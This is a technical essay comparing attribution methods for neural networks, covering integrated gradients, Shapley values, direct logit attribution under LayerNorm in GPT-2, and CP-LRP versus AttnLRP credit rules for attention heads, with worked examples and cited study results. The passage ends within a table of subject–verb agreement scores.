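To justify integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues cited a theorem from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) and stated that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then stated that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averaging over several paths produces other methods that meet the same conditions, including the Shapley value. In their example, the function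 is the minimum of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 to each. They called a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

The step about symmetry failed first. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, noticed that symmetry restricts the path only when two inputs have equal values and equal baselines. They constructed a path that is straight in that case and bends in others. Their path from (0, 0) to (3, 2) is a = t² + 2t and b = t² + t, which gives a credit of 3.7 to a and 8.3 to b for the function a·b². Lerma and Lucas call the example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines without a justification. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) bends the path for a practical reason. It adapts the path to the model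 to reduce noise, and includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry.

A year later, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) found a flaw in the step about path methods. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, they pointed out that Friedman's theorem covers only costs that never fall as demand rises and shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so attribution methods have to allow negative credit. Methods that use paths that double back then satisfy the conditions too.

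One of their counterexamples uses this same function, x₁x₂². The path goes once around a square and then along the diagonal. With the square stretched to fit a = 3 and b = 2, the path raises a, raises b, lowers a, lowers b and then raises both together. Going around the rectangle adds 12 to b's credit and subtracts 12 from a's. The diagonal adds 4 to a's credit and 8 to b's, so the final credits are −8 for a and 20 for b. They add up to 12, but a's credit is negative even though raising a never lowers the output.

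Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no input get negative credit if moving the inputs from the baseline toward their values never lowers the output. Completeness, linearity and dummy then allow exactly the averages of paths that never double back. This excludes −8 and 20 but still permits every split from 0 and 12 to 12 and 0. The condition also closes the same gap in the proofs by Sundararajan and Najmi.

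Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved four corrected uniqueness results in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Each adds assumptions that single out the straight-line path.

- A single path, scale invariance and symmetry. Scale invariance gives the path one shape, which stretches to fit any input and baseline. Symmetry makes that shape a diagonal when every input goes from 0 to 1, so it has to be a straight line everywhere. This rules out the bent path of Lerma and Lucas. The Shapley value drops out only because the result assumes a single path.
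- Proportionality, together with linearity, completeness, scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. This is the corrected version of the result by Sundararajan and Najmi.
- Symmetric monotonicity, together with completeness, dummy and linearity. If one input affects the output at least as strongly as another at every point between baseline and input, it must get at least as much credit per unit of change. In (a + b)³ the two inputs always have equal effects. At a = 5 and b = 1, integrated gradients gives both 36 per unit, whereas the Shapley value gives 34 and 46. Networks with ReLU need a slightly stronger version.
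- A rule for products of powers, together with a continuity condition. The rule divides credit in proportion to the exponents, so a gets one third of a·b² and b gets two thirds. Continuity extends this to any smooth function that polynomials approximate more and more closely.

The last result assumes how credit for a·b² should be split. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the rule with a more extreme case, in which one input has an exponent of 100 and the other an exponent of 1. The Shapley value still splits the credit equally, which they call naive. Their argument is good if credit should reflect how often the function uses each input, but weaker if the analyst wants to know what happens when an input is missing, since removing either one makes the product zero. They think it unlikely that a single best method exists, and suggest using the added conditions to identify when integrated gradients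 is suitable.

### Choices that the theorems leave open

These theorems all assume that a baseline has already been chosen. With a black baseline image, any pixel that is already black gets zero credit, which Lundstrom and colleagues note is a problem when the picture shows a blackbird. The user's purpose can also determine the baseline. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, an applicant is refused a loan and wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and all the credit goes to features the applicant can change, such as education.

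Some versions of the Shapley value replace the baseline by setting v(S) to the average output over training examples that match the input on the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can credit a feature the model never uses. Suppose the model computes y², and the input has x = 5 and y = 5. Almost all the other data have x = 1, with y equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. Either feature alone identifies the input, so each gets half of 25 − 2.5, or 11.25. Shapley's theorem still holds for the table v, but the attributions no longer satisfy the dummy axiom for the model. The result may be useful to someone asking what x reveals about the output, but it would mislead an auditor checking whether the model uses x.

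The path is also a choice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that, for a fixed path, a short list of conditions allows only one way to allocate credit along it. They therefore look for a principle that selects the path, and choose the flow that turns a reference distribution into the data with the least total squared speed. They describe the resulting explanation as canonical only relative to that transport problem.

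Practical concerns also affect the choice. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas an exact Shapley value needs the output for every subset of inputs. Computing the Shapley value also requires running the network on mixtures, such as a photograph with scattered black pixels, that may be unlike anything in the training data. Integrated gradients uses darker copies of the photograph instead. This advantage is less clear for text, because a word's vector scaled by half is usually not the vector of any word.

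Finally, the analyst has to decide what counts as a player. As the players get smaller, the Shapley value approaches integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi explain this by cutting each input's change into m equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. For a·b² with a zero baseline, a's total is then 4 + 2/m. This gives 6 with whole inputs as players, 5 with halves and 4.2 with tenths, approaching the 4 that integrated gradients gives. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) relies on a general form of this convergence to train one explainer on grids of different resolutions.

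Writing the function as a·b₁·b₂ and treating the two copies of b as separate players also gives 4 and 8. Each of the three players gets 4, so b gets 8 in total. No input is squared in this version, and the methods agree. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that only one method satisfies a particular set of conditions for functions of this kind, including those with added terms that each depend on one input.

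Integrated gradients also gives 6 and 6 if the network receives the area of the base, c = 4, instead of its side, because the volume is then a·c. Scale invariance does not prevent this change, because it covers changes of unit and zero point but not squaring. The Shapley value is 6 and 6 whether the network receives the side or the area, because it uses only the baseline and actual values.

The same issue arises in language models when a tokenizer splits one word into two tokens. Suppose the output is 12 when a one-token word and a two-token word are both complete, and 0 otherwise. With tokens as players, the Shapley value gives 4 to each token, so the words get 4 and 8. With words as players, each word gets 6.

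## The normalization layer before the output

The examples so far had two or three inputs, but the last step before a transformer's logits involves every component, because the model divides the final residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies fixed weights and constants. RMSNorm skips the subtraction. An analyst can merge every operation except the division into neighboring matrices. The divisor depends on what every attention head and MLP has added to the stream.

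Direct logit attribution freezes the normalization layer's divisor. The analyst runs the model, records the divisor, and divides each component's output by it. Projecting the result onto a token's direction in the output matrix gives the component's share of that token's logit. Because the divisor is held constant, the shares add up to the logit, apart from any constant terms. Researchers use these shares to find which heads and MLPs raised an answer's logit. Attribution graphs freeze the same divisor.

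### A component that acts only through the divisor

Suppose two components write (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the residual stream. Their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5. The model divides the sum by this length (the root mean square differs from it only by a constant factor), and the output is the first coordinate of the result, 3/5 = 0.6. Direct logit attribution gives 3/5 = 0.6 to the first component and 0/5 = 0 to the second, which is an exact decomposition because the two values add up to the output.

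Removing the second component leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, so the output rises to 3/3 = 1. The component's direct effect is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. It writes nothing in the direction that the output reads, but it lowers the output by making the stream longer. Removing the first component brings the output to 0, so its direct effect is 0.6. The two direct effects add up to 0.2, although the original output is 0.6.

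Here the model recomputes the divisor after the removal, unlike in McGrath and colleagues' version of the direct effect, which holds it fixed.

Other methods divide the 0.6 in other ways. The table uses a baseline of zeros for the Shapley value and integrated gradients. Normalization layers add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, and the example sets it to 0.00001.

| Method | Credit for (3, 0) | Credit for (0, 4) | Sum |
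|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.31 | −2.71 | 0.6 |
| Direct effect | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times value | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |

The first three are all exact, but they give the second component no credit, a little negative credit and a lot of negative credit, respectively. The integrated gradients result is hard to use because it grows without limit as the small constant shrinks. The straight line from the baseline starts where the vector being normalized is almost zero, and the gradients there are enormous. Gradients taken at the input itself add up to zero because scaling the whole stream doesn't change the normalized vector.

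### How large the gap is in GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap between direct logit attribution and the direct effect in a language model. Write r for the final residual stream, c for one component's output, u for the direction of the output token, and σ(r) for the divisor computed from r. With the fixed parts of the layer merged into u, the two measures are

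DLA(c) = u·c / σ(r)

DE(c) = u·r / σ(r) − u·(r − c) / σ(r − c)

Subtracting one from the other gives

DE(c) − DLA(c) = u·(r − c) × [1/σ(r) − 1/σ(r − c)]

The gap is the contribution of all the other components multiplied by the change in the reciprocal of the divisor. In the example, this is 3 × (1/5 − 1/3) = −0.4. A small component can therefore have a large relative error. Suppose a head adds 0.1 to a logit and the rest of the model adds 10. If removing the head shrinks the divisor by 1%, the rest of the model's contribution grows to about 10.1. This growth cancels the loss of the head's 0.1, so the head's direct effect is close to zero.

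Baroni and colleagues computed both measures for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average absolute difference between the two measures was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. This difference was 58% in a copy of the model after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on text) and 0% in a copy that they had fine-tuned to work without normalization.

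The 0% follows from the formulas, because the bracket in the last equation is zero if σ is the same for every stream. The 49% is the informative result, but it is an average for single-token logits. Many studies look at the difference between two tokens' logits instead. The gap then depends on how strongly the other components favor one token over the other, so the relative error could be larger or smaller.

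A frozen final divisor is one number shared by all heads, so it changes the magnitudes of their contributions but not their rankings. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) takes the common view that the divisor affects only scale, treating it as roughly constant across heads at a given step. It lists the divisor as the least severe of three errors in direct attribution, behind the responses of later attention heads and MLPs. This view doesn't account for how the divisor changes when a head is removed, which differs from head to head. Baroni and colleagues saw no consistent proportional relationship between the two measures across samples, so rescaling one would not recover the other.

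An older study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), found much better agreement. It used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" to study how GPT-2 Small favors end years above 32. The researchers mostly multiplied each component's output by the output matrix, which gives direct logit attribution up to a scale factor. As a check, they replaced the outputs of important neurons in a late MLP with outputs from a sentence whose start year ended in 01, changing only the direct path to the logits and allowing the final normalization to change. The two methods gave nearly identical patterns of favored and disfavored years, differing only in magnitude.

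The two results are compatible. Hanna and colleagues replaced a neuron's output with its output on a very similar sentence, which probably changes the stream's length less than removing a whole head does. They also chose neurons with large effects on the answer and compared patterns across years, whereas Baroni and colleagues averaged numerical errors over all heads, including those that contribute almost nothing. Direct logit attribution can therefore identify which years a strong neuron favors and still poorly estimate how removing an arbitrary head changes one logit.

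Some disagreements involve the sign as well as the size. In *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026), frozen-divisor attribution and a derivative-based measure give opposite signs for the same component, both for an MLP in Qwen2.5 and for an attention layer in Llama 3.2. The divisor alone may not explain these reversals, because the two measures also differ in other ways, and freezing the final divisor did not change the signs of the overall gains in that study.

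### Confidence neurons

The (0, 4) component has close counterparts in real models. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but almost no direct influence on the logits. They call these entropy neurons, and Baroni and colleagues call them confidence neurons. Training usually penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful.

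These neurons write to directions that have almost no effect on any logit through the output matrix. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions and about a dozen such directions. Writing to them makes the stream longer, so the final normalization divides everything else by a larger number. This makes the model less confident without changing the order of the tokens. Suppose three tokens have scores of 30, 20 and 10 before the division. A divisor of 5 gives logits of 6, 4 and 2, and the top token gets a probability of 87%. A divisor of 10 gives logits of 3, 2 and 1, and the top token gets 67%.

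Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing a neuron's activation at its average value and measuring the change in the model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. They did this once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons the difference was large, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained. They found such neurons in several model families with up to 7 billion parameters. On repeated text, the neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss when it does not.

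Direct logit attribution gives these neurons almost no credit. That is reasonable when explaining why the model ranked one token above another, because the neurons barely affect the ranking. But they are the reason the model was 67% sure instead of 87%, and the attribution leaves that out.

### Deleting activations with the divisor frozen

An analyst can also freeze a divisor during an intervention to separate a deleted activation's contribution from the rescaling its deletion causes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this to backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which become more important when an analyst removes the heads that normally do a task. With all normalization divisors frozen at their original values, the known backup heads kept about 81% of their growth in importance, so roughly a fifth of the apparent self-repair depended on rescaling. Freezing also made it easier to distinguish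 the backup heads from other heads.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports less tidy results for models that mix ordinary and linear attention layers. Just before each ordinary attention layer, a few entries in the first token's vector become far larger than the rest. Su and colleagues set the four largest entries to zero at each of these points and tested the models on four tasks that require finding information in a text. The normalization here comes before attention layers rather than before the output, but the arithmetic is the same.

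Rescaling matters a great deal when the deleted entries are this large. The vector (100, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of about 50, so normalization turns each 1 into 0.02. Deleting the 100 lowers the root mean square to 0.87, and each 1 then becomes 1.15, which is 58 times as large. Freezing the divisor keeps these entries at 0.02.

| Model | Accuracy with no deletion | Deletion, divisor recomputed | Deletion, divisor frozen |
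|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Freezing the divisor reduced the damage from the deletion in the smaller model and increased it in the larger one. The contrast was sharpest on a task that asks for facts from web pages, where the smaller model's accuracy fell from 30.5% to 2.3% with an ordinary deletion but only to 29.7% with a frozen divisor. The larger model's accuracy fell from 53.1% to 41.4% with an ordinary deletion and to 19.5% with a frozen divisor. Su and colleagues conclude that rescaling changes the effects of the deletion but does not account for all of the damage. With only two models, it remains unclear why the effects went in opposite directions, but an analyst can't assume that recomputing the divisor always exaggerates a component's importance.

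### Whether a retrained model explains the original

Baroni and colleagues made the two measures agree by changing the model. They built on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024), which replaced the divisors in GPT-2 Small with fixed averages. Using one number for different tokens changes the output, unlike the freezing in direct logit attribution, which keeps the divisor that the model computed for each token. Heimersheim found that replacing all the divisors at once broke the model beyond repair, so the method removes one normalization at a time and fine-tunes the model in between. Baroni and colleagues extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

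Removing normalization raised the loss only slightly on most text. On held-out web text, GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.08 without normalization, compared with 3.01 after the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning and 3.10 for the original model. On a second, filtered collection of text, the four models without normalization had losses 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking a model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by roughly 0.05. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an increase of only 0.009 after removing all 25 normalizations from a GPT-2-sized model with a different attention function.

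On the unfiltered version of the second collection, the largest model's mean loss jumped from 2.4 to 130, although its median barely changed. Three texts out of 10,000 caused the jump. They contained characters, such as tabs, that the fine-tuning data lacked, and the model became extremely confident in wrong predictions. Normalization limits the length of the stream and therefore the size of the logits, so removing the division removes that limit. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) also finds that the final normalization anchors the scale of the output, and that a model without it is more fragile. Removing only the earlier normalization layers and keeping the final one would be safer, but it would also keep the conflict between direct logit attribution and the direct effect.

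Removing normalization also did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching without a separate run for each component. Researchers had blamed normalization for much of the method's error, because a gradient misses any change that only makes the stream longer or shorter. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with real activation patching on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people received something. Removing normalization changed the accuracy of the estimates by an average of −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Direct logit attribution skips only the final division, whereas the effect of a patch at an earlier layer also passes through attention and MLPs, which still have nonlinear steps.

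Heimersheim took the retrained model's good performance as evidence that treating normalization as linear probably hides no important behavior, but noted that nobody knew whether findings from the retrained model would carry over to the original. Baroni and colleagues describe the internals of the two versions as similar but recommend caution in using one as a stand-in for the other, and they measured differences that support this caution. In GPT-2 Medium with normalization, the first token's vector grows in length from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer, while in the retrained version it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45% in the retrained version.

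The confidence neurons are the clearest case. The retrained GPT-2 Medium still has them, with the same large weights pointing in the same ignored directions, but fixing the top three at their average values no longer changes the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are). In the original model, this reduced entropy by more than 3%. The retrained model is also more confident overall, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. The loss of these neurons' effect does not fully explain the change in performance. When Baroni and colleagues disabled them in an ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, the entropy matched that of the version without normalization, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained.

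Retraining therefore shows that a model can predict text almost as well without the division. It does not show that the original model ignores the division. An explanation that gives the confidence neurons no role would be correct for the retrained model but wrong about how the original sets its confidence. An analyst can account for the gap without retraining the model, because the formula above splits each direct effect into what the component writes and how it rescales everything else. For (0, 4), the first part is 0 and the second is −0.4.

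## Whether credit passes through attention weights

The two main versions of LRP for transformers both freeze the normalization divisor, but they treat attention differently. CP-LRP freezes the attention weights and gives all the credit to the values, as the attribution graphs of Claude do. AttnLRP splits the credit equally between the values and the attention weights, then passes the weights' half back to the queries and keys that set them. Researchers still use both conventions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists CP-LRP and a newer method called DAVE as freezing the weights, and AttnLRP as passing credit through them.

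Whether credit passes through attention weights determines whether an explanation can include words that steer attention. Suppose an attention head reads a city's name because the word "capital" appears earlier in the prompt. CP-LRP credits the city's name for the information the head reads, but gives "capital" no credit for directing attention to that name.

### Two rules for the same head

For one output O of a head, let aᵢ be the attention weight on token i and vᵢ that token's value, so O is the sum of the products aᵢvᵢ. R(O) is the credit that reaches the output. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proposed the rule now known as CP-LRP, for conservative propagation:

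R(vᵢ) = (aᵢvᵢ / O) · R(O)

The weights count as constants, so queries and keys get no credit. This is the signal-takes-all rule for LSTM gates, applied to attention.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) objected in *AttnLRP* that stopping the credit at softmax avoids the problem of explaining nonlinear operations.

- Each product is split equally between its weight and its value: R(vᵢ) = R(aᵢ) = ½ · (aᵢvᵢ / O) · R(O).
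- Softmax passes the weights' credit back to the attention scores zᵢ: R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σⱼ R(aⱼ)). This formula comes from approximating softmax by a straight line at the current scores.
- Each score is the product of a query and a key, which get half of its credit each.

The head from the earlier example puts weight 0.8 on token A and 0.2 on token B, reads a value of 10 from A and 5 from B, and outputs 9. Scores of 1.4 for A and 0 for B produce these weights, to two decimal places. CP-LRP gives 8 units of credit to A's value and 1 to B's.

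AttnLRP gives the values half as much, 4 and 0.5, and gives the weights the same amounts, a total of 4.5. A's score then gets 1.4 × (4 − 0.8 × 4.5) = 0.56, split equally between the query and A's key, 0.28 each. B's score is zero, so it gets nothing.

| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| A's value | 8 | 4 |
| B's value | 1 | 0.5 |
| A's key | 0 | 0.28 |
| B's key | 0 | 0 |
| Query | 0 | 0.28 |
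| Hidden constant in softmax | 0 | 3.94 |
| Sum | 9 | 9 |

The leave-one-out scores for this head are 4 for A and −1 for B. Of the two methods, AttnLRP comes closer for A, with 4.28 from A's value and key together, but neither gives B a negative score.

### The credit that softmax absorbs

AttnLRP's numbers add up to 9 only if the hidden constant counts as a recipient of credit, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that it should. When all the scores are zero, softmax still gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. They treat this part like the constant term in a linear layer, which also receives credit under LRP, and regard the credit as preserved. They mention spreading it over the inputs instead, but found that earlier versions of LRP that forced strict conservation here were numerically unstable.

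*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the output score reached the input in vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the score and CP-LRP kept 0.82. The paper therefore uses CP-LRP by default and describes AttnLRP's rule as a heuristic that sharpens contrast. On one standard model, however, AttnLRP's rule was better at locating the object in the picture, so a map can lose most of the total score and still put its highest values in the right place.

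The softmax rule can also assign different credit when the same constant is added to every score, although this doesn't change the head's output. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to both scores leaves the weights at 0.8 and 0.2. But with scores of 6.4 and 5, the rule gives 2.56 to A's score and −2 to B's. The scores together still get 0.56, but half of each score's credit goes to the key, so B's total credit changes from 0.5 to −0.5. B's credit now has the same sign as its leave-one-out score, but only because of the added constant.

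The halving also compounds across layers. AttnLRP passes back half as much credit through each value vector as CP-LRP does, so a word whose information passes through value vectors in three successive layers gets one eighth as much by that route. Credit that follows the residual stream past the heads isn't halved, so it makes up a larger share of the total under AttnLRP than under CP-LRP.

### What the first experiments compared

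Ali and colleagues developed CP-LRP to repair gradient times input, which counts a product once for each factor. In the example, gradient times input gives 9 to the values, 1.12 to the keys and 1.12 to the query, which is 2.24 too much. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the excess comes from twice the covariance between the scores and the vectors that the head reads. In normalization layers, almost all the credit disappears instead. CP-LRP freezes the attention weights to remove the excess and the normalization divisor to prevent the loss.

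Freezing the divisor and freezing the attention weights were tested separately and together on nine datasets of text, molecules and handwritten digits. For text, the test started with a sentence of blank tokens, restored the words from most to least relevant, and tracked the probability of the correct class. A good ranking raises the probability early, which gives a score closer to 1. Freezing the divisor alone improved the score by 0.005 to 0.083 over gradient times input. Freezing the attention weights as well added only 0.001 to 0.015. On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, freezing the attention weights alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911.

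Most of CP-LRP's advantage in this test therefore came from freezing the divisor, which AttnLRP also does. The experiments support freezing the attention weights over using their plain gradient, but they predate AttnLRP by two years and provide little evidence for choosing between it and CP-LRP.

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP and found that AttnLRP scored higher on every model. They removed tokens in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. For Llama 2 on IMDB, the area was 2.50 with AttnLRP and 1.72 with CP-LRP. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia, the areas were 10.93 and 7.85. In a vision transformer, the difference was small, 6.19 against 6.06, once both methods used the same rule for linear layers.

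Achtibat and colleagues also tested question answering, where the most relevant token should fall inside the passage that contains the answer. In Mixtral 8x7b, it did so 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. They attribute this large gap to Mixtral's additional nonlinear parts, which are the softmax functions that route each token to different MLPs and the gates inside those MLPs. In Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers, the rates were 94% and 91%. The Mixtral result is therefore good evidence for AttnLRP as a whole, but weak evidence about whether credit should pass through attention weights.

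### Film reviews in BERT

You et al. compared the same two methods with leave-one-out. They used BERT-base, a 12-layer model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from two datasets, SST, which has single sentences, and IMDB. They computed each leave-one-out score by masking one token so that no other position could attend to it and recording the change in the predicted class's logit.

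They also removed tokens in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, as Achtibat and colleagues had done. The gap in the table is the summary score for the first order minus the score for the second, so a higher gap is better.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
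| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap. AttnLRP is better at finding words whose early removal hurts the prediction, while CP-LRP is better at finding words that can be removed with little effect on it. On IMDB, the two methods' correlations with leave-one-out are almost equal, and CP-LRP has the larger gap.

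The last row makes it harder to pick a winner. Leave-one-out is the benchmark for the correlations, but its gap is smaller than AttnLRP's on SST and less than half of either method's on IMDB. Redundancy is a likely reason. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word may change the prediction little because the other remains, so both get low leave-one-out scores. Deleting both could change the prediction a lot, so a method that ranks both highly does better on the removal test. According to You and colleagues, correlated words in longer texts may also explain why CP-LRP's advantage in correlation nearly vanished on IMDB. The two tests on IMDB also removed different units, single tokens for the correlation and blocks of 16 tokens for the gap.

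### Freezing attention one layer at a time

You and colleagues then started with AttnLRP and switched layers to CP-LRP's treatment of attention. On SST, changing a single layer helped most at layer 10, where it raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.32. Changing the first six layers raised it to 0.29, and changing the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from changing all twelve. They conclude from this that credit passing through softmax does the most damage in the middle and later layers.

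The IMDB results fit that conclusion less well. Changing the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but changing only the last two lowered it to 0.20. The best set of layers also depends on the measure. On SST, freezing every layer except the first gave a gap of 0.98, compared with 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.79 for CP-LRP. An analyst can therefore use different rules in different layers, although a mixture tuned to one dataset may not suit another.

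They offer two explanations for the errors at softmax. The structural one is that softmax produces equal weights by default when all the scores are equal, so those weights are not evidence about the input. They argue that LRP then spreads credit evenly over the tokens even when removing any one of them would change almost nothing. The formula suggests a slightly different fault. When all the scores are zero, the formula passes no credit back to them, and the half of the credit that went to the weights ends up in the hidden constant.

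The other explanation is that a straight line approximates softmax poorly when the scores are large and similar. Suppose A and B both have scores of 10, with values of 10 and 5 as before. Each gets half of the attention, and the head outputs 7.5. AttnLRP assigns 6.25 to A's score and −6.25 to B's. But lowering A's score to zero moves nearly all the attention to B and reduces the output by only 2.5, and lowering B's score to zero raises it by 2.5. The slope at the current scores overstates the effect of changing a score that much. Several of the middle and later layers in BERT have fairly flat attention, which is consistent with this explanation.

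The experiment can't separate the effect of the softmax rule from that of the equal split, because switching a layer to CP-LRP removes the softmax rule and also doubles the credit that the values get. You et al. acknowledge that the difference reflects both changes. Giving the values all the credit in some heads and half in others, with no softmax rule in either case, would show the effect of the doubling alone.

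Masking a token shifts attention, and CP-LRP leaves out this shift because it freezes the attention weights. On SST, CP-LRP still gave better agreement than AttnLRP, which estimates the shift.

### Tracing which name the model should say

More pathways helped in a different task, indirect-object identification, which uses sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". In 2023 Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that does this in GPT-2 Small. Some heads detect that "Bob" appears twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to change the queries of the name mover heads near the end of the circuit, so that the name movers attend to "Alice" instead of "Bob" and copy that name. The copying uses values, but which name is copied depends on queries.

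*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) used this task to test a method called UNPACK. The method starts with each component's direct contribution to the logit and works backward. At an attention head, it first divides the credit among the positions that the head reads, then passes each position's share to the earlier components that contributed to that position. One version follows only the components that contributed to the keys, with the query fixed. The other splits the credit equally among the routes through keys, queries and values.

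Each version has three variants, which differ in how they handle MLPs and weight positions. In tests on 100 prompts, the right name received the most credit in 38%, 55% and 58% of cases with keys alone, and in 98% to 99% with all three routes. These figures exclude the special token at the start of the prompt, which heads often attend to when no other token is useful. Including it lowers the figures to 1% to 21% with keys alone and 51% to 97% with all three routes.

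This large improvement isn't a test of AttnLRP against CP-LRP, because CP-LRP passes credit through values, which the key-only version of UNPACK omits along with queries. Chen and colleagues had no version that passed credit through values alone. Since the model copies the answer from the prompt through values, restoring that route could account for much of the gain.

Other results give more direct evidence that queries matter. Chen and colleagues traced credit back from particular heads to test whether UNPACK recovers the links in the known circuit. S-inhibition heads appeared among the top 100 contributors to the name movers' queries in every case, with a median rank of 1 among attention heads. Two other links ran through values and keys, and UNPACK found them in at least 95% of cases. A top-100 cutoff is generous, but the median ranks were all 3 or better. The circuit uses all three routes,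 so a method that follows only one would miss some links.

In control prompts with three different names, the third name got about 24% of the positive credit for its own logit. In the original prompts, the second mention of the wrong name, "Bob", got only 7% of the credit for the "Bob" logit, while the first got 22%. This fits the circuit, in which the second mention triggers the suppression. In the key-only version, credit also dropped at the second mention, to 8%, but the first mention got just 16%.

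UNPACK's totals are not exact. Shares become very large when contributions nearly cancel, as in the earlier example where contributions of 3 and −2 turned a credit of 10 into 30 and −20. To limit this, Chen and colleagues set a minimum divisor of 80% of the sum of the absolute contributions. Here that sum is 5, so the divisor is 4 and the shares are 7.5 and −5. These add up to 2.5, so three quarters of the original credit is lost.

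In a check on ten prompts, removing the floor conserved credit exactly but made the results less useful for finding the right name. Without a floor, the right name got more credit than the first mention of the other name in seven prompts and more than the second mention in five. With a floor of 20% or higher, it got more credit than either mention in all ten.

The method gave similar rankings in the Pythia models. At every size from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the right name had the most credit on every prompt. All of this evidence comes from one task with short sentences, and the right name is also the word the model outputs. Chen and colleagues note that some credit would go to the name's position simply because the model copies the name.

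### Subjects and verbs

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared methods across three model families and found that none was consistently best. In their task, the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and the explanation should point to the verb's subject. They built a dataset of about 29,000 sentences from real text and explained the difference between the two verb forms' logits, using only sentences that the model got right.

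They tested CP-LRP (which they call LRP), AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit also freezes the attention weights and the normalization divisor, but it doesn't trace the credit for MLP outputs further back. The table shows one of their measures, the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank. It is 1 if the subject always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
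|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.64 | 0.71 | not tested |
| BERT-large | 0.52 | 0.58 | not tested |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
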